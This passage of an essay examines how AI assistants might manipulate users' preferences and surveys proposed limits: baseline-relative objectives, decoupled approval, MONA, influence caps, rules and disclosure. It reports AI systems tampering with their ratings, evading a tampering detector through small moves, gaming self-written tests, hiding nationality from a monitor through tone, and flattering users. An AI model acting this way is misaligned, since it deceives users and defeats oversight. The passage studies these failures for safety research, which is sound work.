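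Her corrections could even make the problem worse. If she complains about blunt reminders but not about the slanted descriptions, an assistant that learns from complaints will drop the reminders and keep slanting the descriptions. This is consistent with the ratings of real conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, in which people seemed to disapprove of influence mainly when they had noticed it.

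Christiano's proposal addresses this problem by having the agent predict Alice's objections rather than wait for them. She doesn't have to notice the slanted descriptions if the assistant can work out that she would object to them. This is a substantial advantage over learning from her complaints, but it requires the assistant to have an accurate description of how it influences her, which an assistant trained on ratings may lack.

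Being able to leave also protects Alice less than it seems to. By the time she thinks of cancelling, the assistant may hold her food diary, recipes and shopping account, which makes leaving harder. If she leaves because it is dull, its makers learn to make it more entertaining. If she never suspects manipulation, it gives her no reason to leave, so competition between assistants will not discourage it.

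### When Alice wants the assistant to change her

The wish not to be manipulated is harder to serve because people sometimes want to be influenced. Alice, for example, asked the assistant to help her eat well and to refuse her own later requests. She might be delighted if it also taught her to like lentils.

A commenter on Christiano's post imagines an AI that gives no weight to wishes it has produced by deceiving or manipulating people. It goes by what they would have wanted if they had known about the deception and the AI had not intentionally altered them. People would usually object to such alteration, so the AI would usually avoid it. But the commenter allows exceptions for people who want to change, such as those who wish they were better at sticking to diets. The commenter also finds "intentionally" hard to define, because the AI's mere existence alters people somewhat.

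The natural fix, allowing whatever influence Alice wants, could still permit manipulation, as an example from the AI safety researcher Max Harms shows. On Monday, a man called Max wants his Tuesday self to want to want to exercise. He is also wary of tampering with his own mind and doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that does what Max wants could manipulate him into the new attitude anyway, because on Monday he wants his later self to have it. Harms thinks the AI should follow Max's instructions and leave the underlying wish alone, even if Max's mistrust is unjustified. It could give him certain values in future if he commanded it to, but it should not do so merely because it has worked out that he would like the result.

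Alice could be in the same position. On Monday she wants to enjoy vegetables, but she also hates the idea of anyone changing her tastes behind her back. An assistant that weighs her wishes against each other might find the first one stronger and manipulate her to satisfy it. An assistant that follows her instructions gives her only the recipes she asked for. Here she is protected because the assistant acts on what she said and doesn't infer what she would welcome, which is the opposite of what protected her from hidden influence.

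Alice's instructions don't protect her when they are broad or conflict. "Get me to stick to this, whatever it takes" permits nearly anything. And if she asks the assistant to refuse to order fast food, then says on Tuesday, "Leave me alone and order the burger," deferring to her doesn't settle which instruction it should follow, because both are hers. Always following the latest one would make her earlier request useless, but letting the earlier one bind her could trap her in a diet she no longer wants.

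Unlike Christiano, Harms also doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) therefore proposes giving the AI the overriding objective of empowering designated people to guide, correct and control it. Manipulating Alice would presumably count against this objective even if she ended up content, because she would be less able to guide an AI that had steered her judgement. Wilbin, introducing an interview with Harms, reports that essentially no empirical work has followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers that test the idea in practice. The "designated people" could also be the company that sells the assistant, and the company's control over the assistant wouldn't stop it from using the assistant to manipulate Alice.

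### When the change also changes the judge

Another safeguard is to ask whether Alice is glad afterwards. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who made the case for nudging, proposed such a test for governments, under which a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off because of it.

The test is stricter than a satisfaction survey. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) explains that it concerns what a person would say under ideal conditions, with all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needs and no irrational thinking. He adds that the question should be whether she is glad that someone nudged her, not only whether she is glad of her choice. Some people would rather make their own mistakes. Alice might enjoy her burgers and still resent the way she came to want them, and a properly worded question would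 reveal that resentment.

In 2019, Paul and Sunstein identified a deeper problem with the test. Some choices change the values of the person who makes them, so the person who later judges the intervention is partly a product of it. Pettigrew illustrates this with someone who values a life without children. A government nudges them into adopting a child, knowing that parents usually come to value their new lives more. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet it seems illegitimate, because the government led the person towards a goal they did not have and counted on their goals changing afterwards.

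Even sincere approval in hindsight can be a bad guide. Pettigrew gives another case, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. A woman named Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and sincerely be glad she didn't wait, but that future gladness is a poor reason to conceive now.

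For life-changing choices, Paul and Sunstein call the test indeterminate, because people might be happy whichever option they choose. They suggest that asking which option makes people's lives go better might settle such cases, though it is doubtful that the two lives can be measured on one scale. Less dramatic decisions can raise the same problem. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes Sunstein as accepting that a nudge can create the preference by which people later judge it, and leave them grateful for something they did not want beforehand.

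Alice's assistant could strengthen her resolve until she becomes a keen cook who is proud of her health, or it could soothe her until she eats what she likes and looks back on the diet as a sad, anxious time. In either future, she might sincerely say that the assistant made her life better. If its makers accept her later approval as proof that it served her well, they can endorse whichever future is easier to bring about.

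An obvious repair is to require her approval both before and after. This works well for the Alice in the story. The soothing fails the test because it would have horrified her at the start, while help with her resolve passes if she remains glad of it. The repair also blocks the nudge towards adoption. Pettigrew does not think it solves the problem. He looks for an alternative in his own account of how to choose when a decision will change one's values, which aggregates the utilities of a person's different selves. That requires comparing the selves' ratings, which was also the difficulty in adding natural Bob's ratings to converted Bob's.

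Asking beforehand is less useful if Alice has no settled view. If she had never thought about her diet, she might have accepted either future in advance and approved of either one later. Requiring approval beforehand can also be too strict, because a woman who thinks exercise is for fools would veto a change that she might later value for good reasons.

Both versions of the test also need someone to decide what counts as irrational. Pettigrew discusses a worker who puts £140 a month into a pension and would leave it there unless someone nudged her to pay £200. She gives very little weight to her happiness in retirement. The ideal judge would correct this and welcome the nudge if it is a bias, but would share it and object if it is a reasonable view of her own life. Alice's choice between a burger tonight and her health at seventy raises the same question. Whoever answers it decides which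 of her wishes count, but under the defence of present wishes, only Alice was supposed to decide that.

### What deference does and does not protect against

Deference protects Alice best against influence that serves somebody else. The chatbots promoted sponsored books because the researchers told them to, and an assistant that served only the reader's wishes would have had no reason to do so. It would also have no reason to mention a burger chain in Alice's meal plan because the chain had paid for it. Much commercial manipulation would disappear if assistants really deferred to their users, which is a stronger argument for serving present wishes than critics usually acknowledge.

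Deferring to a user's present wishes also protects her against an assistant, or a company, that thinks it knows better. If she has a clear wish, notices that the assistant is acting against it and says so, a deferential assistant stops. This requires the assistant to obey what she actually says, because an assistant that obeys only what it thinks she would say on reflection can dismiss her refusal as one she would withdraw.

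Deference protects Alice much less when the assistant's influence changes what she would refuse or hides from her what she could refuse. An assistant that judges each act by her present wishes has no direct reason to influence her in these ways, but one that judges by the sum of her ratings does. With either assistant, Alice could still end up abandoning her diet without ever having refused anything, getting what she asks for, and telling anyone who asks that she is glad. Someone objecting on her behalf would need a record of what she first wanted or a view about which changes to a person are acceptable, and her present wishes provide neither.

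## What limits on influence would protect people, and what would they cost?

Alice's present wishes don't determine which changes to her are acceptable, so a designer who wants to protect her has to add a limit that doesn't come from those wishes. Researchers have proposed several, some much better supported by evidence than others.

| Limit | What it blocks | What it lets through | Useful help it loses | Evidence |
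|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the wishes she would have had without the AI | Credit for wishes the AI created | Influence that serves the wishes she would have had anyway | Help in outgrowing those wishes | Worked examples |
| Forbid any departure from the no-AI baseline | All influence | Whatever a poor estimate of the baseline misses | Nearly everything | Worked examples |
| Act only if every set of wishes she could come to hold prefers it to inaction | Plans that any of those sets rates below inaction | Bad methods with agreeable results | Changes that one possible self would reject | Worked examples |
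| Ask for approval of an act the AI did not take | Credit for raising all her ratings at once | Changes that raise her rating of one particular act | Help the judge cannot evaluate | Proof and simulation |
| Train on approval of one step at a time | Influence that pays off at a later step | Flattery within a step | Good plans the judge does not understand | Proof and simulations |
| Cap the size of the change | Large shifts | Small shifts, and shifts that cancel out on average | Large or lasting changes she would welcome | None yet |
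| Written rules | Manipulation that someone recognises | Manipulation that nobody recognises | Some honest persuasion | Indirect |
| Disclosure | Influence that people resist once they see it | Tactics that nobody can flag | Perhaps trust in good advice | Randomised test on people |

### Comparing a person with who she would have been

One way to stop an AI from profiting by a wish it has created is to leave that wish out of the score. Carroll and colleagues define a target that rates each step by the wishes the person would have had at that step if the AI had done nothing. It weights each possible cognitive state θ by how likely it would have been:

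score = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

If Bob starts in his natural state, converting him to conspiracy theories no longer raises the AI's score, because the score uses only the ratings of the Bob who never saw a conspiracy video. This target also makes the AI less likely to keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one when it arrives. An AI judged against the no-AI baseline shows him one last video and then stops, because he would have returned to his natural state without the AI.

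But Derek is no better off. Without the assistant he would still want to be a poet, so an AI serving his no-AI wishes would still make him one, however much he comes to hate it. Under this target, the AI also gets no credit for helping people form better wishes than they would have formed alone.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule. The AI may follow the moment-by-moment target, but only with plans that leave every sequence of cognitive states as likely as it would have been without the AI:

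P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | plan) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | inaction).

This rule blocks influence by definition, but in most of their examples it permits the AI only inaction. It is so strict because it covers a person's whole cognitive state, not just their wishes. An assistant would break it by telling Alice that her usual shop has closed, or by bringing her lunch an hour early. A designer could apply the rule to wishes alone, but would then have to distinguish wishes from beliefs.

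Both versions depend on knowing what Alice would have wanted without the assistant. A company could withhold its assistant from a random group of people and track what they want, but that would give a baseline only for the average user, not for Alice. If half the users became keener on cooking than they would otherwise have been, and the other half became less keen by the same amount, the two groups' averages would match even though every user had changed.

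"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. The 2022 recommender simulation counted random recommendations as doing nothing, but a real video service that did nothing would show a blank page. If all Alice's friends use the same assistant, taking hers away doesn't remove its influence on her. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define.

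### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that permits some influence, which they call unambiguous desirability. The AI may follow a plan only if every set of wishes the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as inaction. In symbols,

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total rating of the whole course of events by the wishes in θ. From the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for any set of wishes without making it worse for another.

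Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant can teach Alice to cook lentils, and that the lessons will give her a taste for them. Her wishes before the change rate an evening's lesson at 7 and an evening without one at 5. Her wishes after the change rate them at 9 and 4. Over ten evenings the totals are

before the change: 70 for lessons, 50 for inaction

after the change: 90 for lessons, 40 for inaction.

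Both sets of wishes prefer the lessons, so the assistant may teach her, even though this changes what she wants.

In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. Natural Bob rates ten steps of inaction at 100 and one video followed by nine steps of inaction at −100 + 90 = −10, so the rule rejects any plan that includes a video. Converted Bob rates the ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but this doesn't help him, because a low rating under either set of wishes can rule out only action. The rule would also leave Diana on her couch, since her numbers are the same as Bob's.

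The rule does stop the assistant from flattering a man into rating everything more generously, because in both moods he would rather it didn't. But the rule can become stricter as an AI becomes more powerful, because an AI that can change people in more ways has to satisfy more possible versions of them. Suppose the assistant could also make Alice hate lentils, and that she would then rate a lesson at −3 and an evening without one at 5. The rule would now forbid the lessons, because it counts all the wishes Alice could come to hold, including those that no sensible plan would ever bring about.

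*Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, but reply that if no action is unambiguously good, designers may need to reconsider whether to build the system at all. That answer is reasonable for a video recommender but harsh for a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people who are often ambivalent about changing.

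### Asking about an act the AI did not take

Other researchers change how an AI learns from a person's ratings, rather than choosing which wishes it should serve. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, give the example of a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. Her wishes become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, and she rates the assistant more highly. They think the problem is that the assistant can influence every means she has of telling it what she wants.

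Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a change to the training procedure. In ordinary training on approval, the person rates the act that the system has just carried out. If the act itself swayed the person, it gets credit for the inflated rating. Decoupled approval separates the two:

1. The system draws two acts independently from the same policy.
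2. It carries out one of them.
3. It asks the person how good the other would have been in the same situation.
4. Training uses the answer to make the act in the question more or less likely, and leaves the act it carried out unrewarded.

An act can still sway the person, but the inflated rating now goes to whichever act the system asks about. Suppose an assistant can give Alice honest advice, which she would rate 6 with a clear head, or flatter her, which she would rate 2. Flattery improves her mood so much that her next rating is 10 points higher, whatever it is about. If the assistant asks about what it just did, honest advice gets 6 and flattery gets 12, so it learns to flatter. Now suppose it flatters half the time and asks about an act chosen independently of what it just did. Half of its questions reach Alice in a good mood, which raises the average rating of both acts by 5 points.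 Honest advice then averages 11 and flattery 7, which restores the true gap of 4 points.

Uesato and colleagues prove this in general. The rating the system receives is δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the person's true approval of the act k in situation s, and c is the distortion caused by the act the system carried out. The average training update then splits into two parts:

E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)].

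The term ∇log π(k|s) is the direction in which training adjusts the system to make act k more likely. Because the system chose the two acts independently, the distortion is a separate factor. It has no effect on average because it is multiplied by a factor that is zero. That factor is zero because the probabilities of all the acts must add up to 1, so a push that favours every act equally changes none of their probabilities.

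The proof assumes that the distortion is the same whichever act the question is about. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic distortions are different, and reshaping a wish is likely to be one of them. Suppose flattery doesn't lift Alice's mood but gives her a taste for flattery, so she then rates flattery 10 points higher and everything else as before. If the assistant flatters her a fraction p of the time, her average rating is 2 + 10p for flattery and 6 for honest advice. Flattery is rated higher once p exceeds 0.4, and each further act of flattery widens the gap. So the method protects Alice against a change that makes her easier to please in general, but much less against one that makes her want the particular thing the assistant supplies.

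The person must also judge each act accurately, including its long-term consequences, and be willing to rate things the assistant hasn't done. The method only removes the reward for swaying her, so it gives an assistant that sways her by accident no incentive to stop.

The method's main test took place in REALab, a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records each rating, so the agent can change its rating by pushing a block. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded rating differed from the true one by more than 10 at any point.

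| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the act just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with the switch to approving single acts, before any decoupling. The detector worked well on an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

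The judge in this simulation was a program, and moving the blocks altered only the record of its ratings. The experiment shows that the method can work in a large neural network when something corrupts the record, but it doesn't test what happens when the judge's own preferences change.

### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that take several steps, such as changing a wish now in order to satisfy it later. Their training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. Training then selects the act with the highest

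immediate reward + approval,

and nothing that happens at later steps feeds back into the score. The short horizon removes the later benefit of a changed wish, while the overseer's forecast supplies the foresight that a short horizon would otherwise lose. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when it chooses a step, a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or later rewards.

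One of their experiments closely resembles the objection to present wishes. A language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to lower the standard and then meet it, by writing correct but very easy tests and passing them with poor programs. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same ratings.

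In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The conventionally trained model, unlike the one trained with MONA, still conveyed nationality through its tone, by describing an English applicant's finances more harshly than an identical Welsh applicant's.

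These are simulations, and they didn't involve any real person's wishes. Farquhar and colleagues say the method cannot cure sycophancy, which matters for chatbots, because a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step. The system also still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, by making the present step look better than it is. And removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model may have learned bad behaviour elsewhere.

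The approval must be a forecast, made before the results are known. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the coded nationality reappeared. A company would make the same mistake if it approved its assistant's replies according to whether users returned the following week, and companies have plenty of data on returning users.

The drawback is that the system learns only plans that make sense to the overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. An assistant trained this way might likewise miss an odd-looking meal plan that suits Alice perfectly. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose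 potential for harm they considered limited. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also argues that short-sighted goals often perform worse and that methods such as MONA recover only part of the lost performance.

Someone also has to act as overseer and forecast how useful each suggestion will be. Alice may be too tired or too trusting to do this well. If the company's dietician does it, the score will include the dietician's view of what is good for Alice, which the system was meant to avoid by serving her present wishes.

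### Capping how far wishes can move

*Constructive Alignment* proposes to limit the change itself. It compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀ and measures the gap between the wishes a person would be expected to have under each at time t:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where d is some measure of distance. An acceptable policy must keep the gap under a ceiling at every step, and its total over time within a budget B:

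Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

A ceiling on the gap limits the slow drift that Alice's veto missed. If her commitment to the diet would otherwise have stayed the same, but each conversation lowers it by 3 points, a ceiling of 10 points rules out the fourth conversation, which would widen the gap to 12.

The formulas don't quite achieve the paper's aims. The ceiling limits the distance from the baseline, not the speed of change as the paper says, so an assistant could use up all 10 points in one evening. The budget adds up the gap at every step, so a lasting change keeps drawing on it. A mild taste for lentils that moves Alice 2 points for 100 weeks uses 200 points, while a violent craze that moves her 50 points for two weeks uses 100. A budget of 150 would forbid the taste and allow the craze, unless the ceiling ruled it out. And because the distance is between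 expected wishes, an assistant equally likely to push her 40 points up or down would have a measured gap of zero. A designer could fix these faults by limiting the change between steps and comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

The measurement problem is harder to fix. Nobody can observe wishes directly, and the right measure of the distance between them depends on whether one represents them as numbers, rankings or probabilities of choosing. As a practical substitute, the paper suggests comparing what people choose in one fixed situation. For example, Alice and a similar person without the assistant could pick dinner from the same menu. But their choices would reveal only wishes relevant to that menu. The paper leaves the ceiling, the budget, the baseline and the measure open, and reports no experiments.

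It adds a separate limit on means, under which the AI should not, on average, increase the factual errors behind a person's wishes. This would rule out the assistant that made online bingo attractive by leaving out the drawbacks, if the user came away believing it was safer than it is. It would allow a good teacher to change a pupil's tastes considerably. But it wouldn't stop an assistant that wore Alice down with accurate remarks about how tired she looked.

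### Rules and warnings

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A rule against manipulation can forbid plain cases, such as lying to Alice or threatening her, without anyone having to estimate a baseline or measure a wish. If the rule is too broad, it can also harm her, because an assistant that avoids all pressure may not argue hard enough when she decides to stop taking her medicine.

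How much a rule protects people depends on how training enforces it. OpenAI's rules did not prevent the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and the filters in the experiment on simulated approval missed subtler steering. Rules work best against manipulation that their enforcers can recognise.

Disclosure lets users recognise manipulation for themselves, and researchers have tested this approach with people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged replies as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could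 open a tagged reply to see the phrase that prompted the tag, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true a statement on the topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those with DISARM moved 78% less towards the chatbot's position. They also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical. DISARM had a much stronger effect than the warnings and labels on sponsored books, which barely changed what people chose. One possible reason is that DISARM explained individual tactics and the motive behind them, while the labels disclosed only that someone had paid. But this is a guess, because the two experiments differed in so many ways.

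The result depends on knowing the chatbot's plans. Smith and colleagues had the chatbot choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the tags came from that plan rather than from the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by reading them, they agreed only moderately (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model asked to do the same agreed with them hardly better than chance (κ between 0.01 and 0.11). A company selling a manipulative assistant would not hand over the assistant's plans, and an assistant that had learned from ratings to soothe Alice might not make any.

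The experiment measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether tags protect wishes. Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, it also doesn't show whether people would become just as suspicious of an honest one if a faulty detector tagged its replies. Smith and colleagues recognise the danger of indiscriminate distrust. To measure it, researchers would have to put false tags on good advice and see how many people ignored the advice.

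### Would the same limits stop people from learning?

A teacher who didn't change her pupils would have failed, and so would a therapist whose patients left wanting exactly what they wanted when they arrived. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. This is a serious objection to limits on influence, especially those that treat all change alike. The strict baseline rule would forbid a music tutor from teaching a pupil to like Bach. A cap would let the tutor begin but stop the lessons once they started to have an effect.

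One reply is to choose a different baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. An AI tutor could then change its pupils as much as a good teacher would, and the limit would apply only to change beyond that. This seems sensible, but the baseline would then be a standard of what ought to happen rather than a fact about what would have happened, and someone has to set that standard. The paper also concedes that comparison with no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, an AI that stayed close to the no-AI baseline would leave a gambling addict to keep gambling.

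Limits could instead vary with the danger. *Constructive Alignment* argues that systems with slight and brief influence need weaker guarantees than ones that stay with a person, adapt to her and influence her strongly. A spelling checker, for example, hardly needs a limit. This approach leaves many harmless tools unrestricted, but it doesn't help the tutor or the therapist, because their influence is strong and lasting when they do their job well.

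Limits on the means of influence do better because they still allow teaching. Under decoupled approval, a tutor can change a pupil through lessons that the pupil or a parent judges worthwhile. The method only tries to stop the tutor from earning credit through the change's effect on the pupil's ratings. A rule against increasing factual errors leaves honest teaching untouched, and so does disclosure, at least if the tags are accurate. But these limits also permit large changes by acceptable means, including some that a person would have refused at the outset.

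People could also give the assistant permission to change them in ways they choose. If Alice asks the assistant to teach her to like lentils, it could raise the cap for that taste alone, for a fixed time. This would restore most of the help that a cap takes away from people who know how they want to change. It would do less for the pupil who has never heard Bach, because she can't ask for a taste she doesn't know exists. An assistant scored on Alice's satisfaction would also gain by persuading her to widen the permission, so someone else would have to ask her for it and record what she agreed to.
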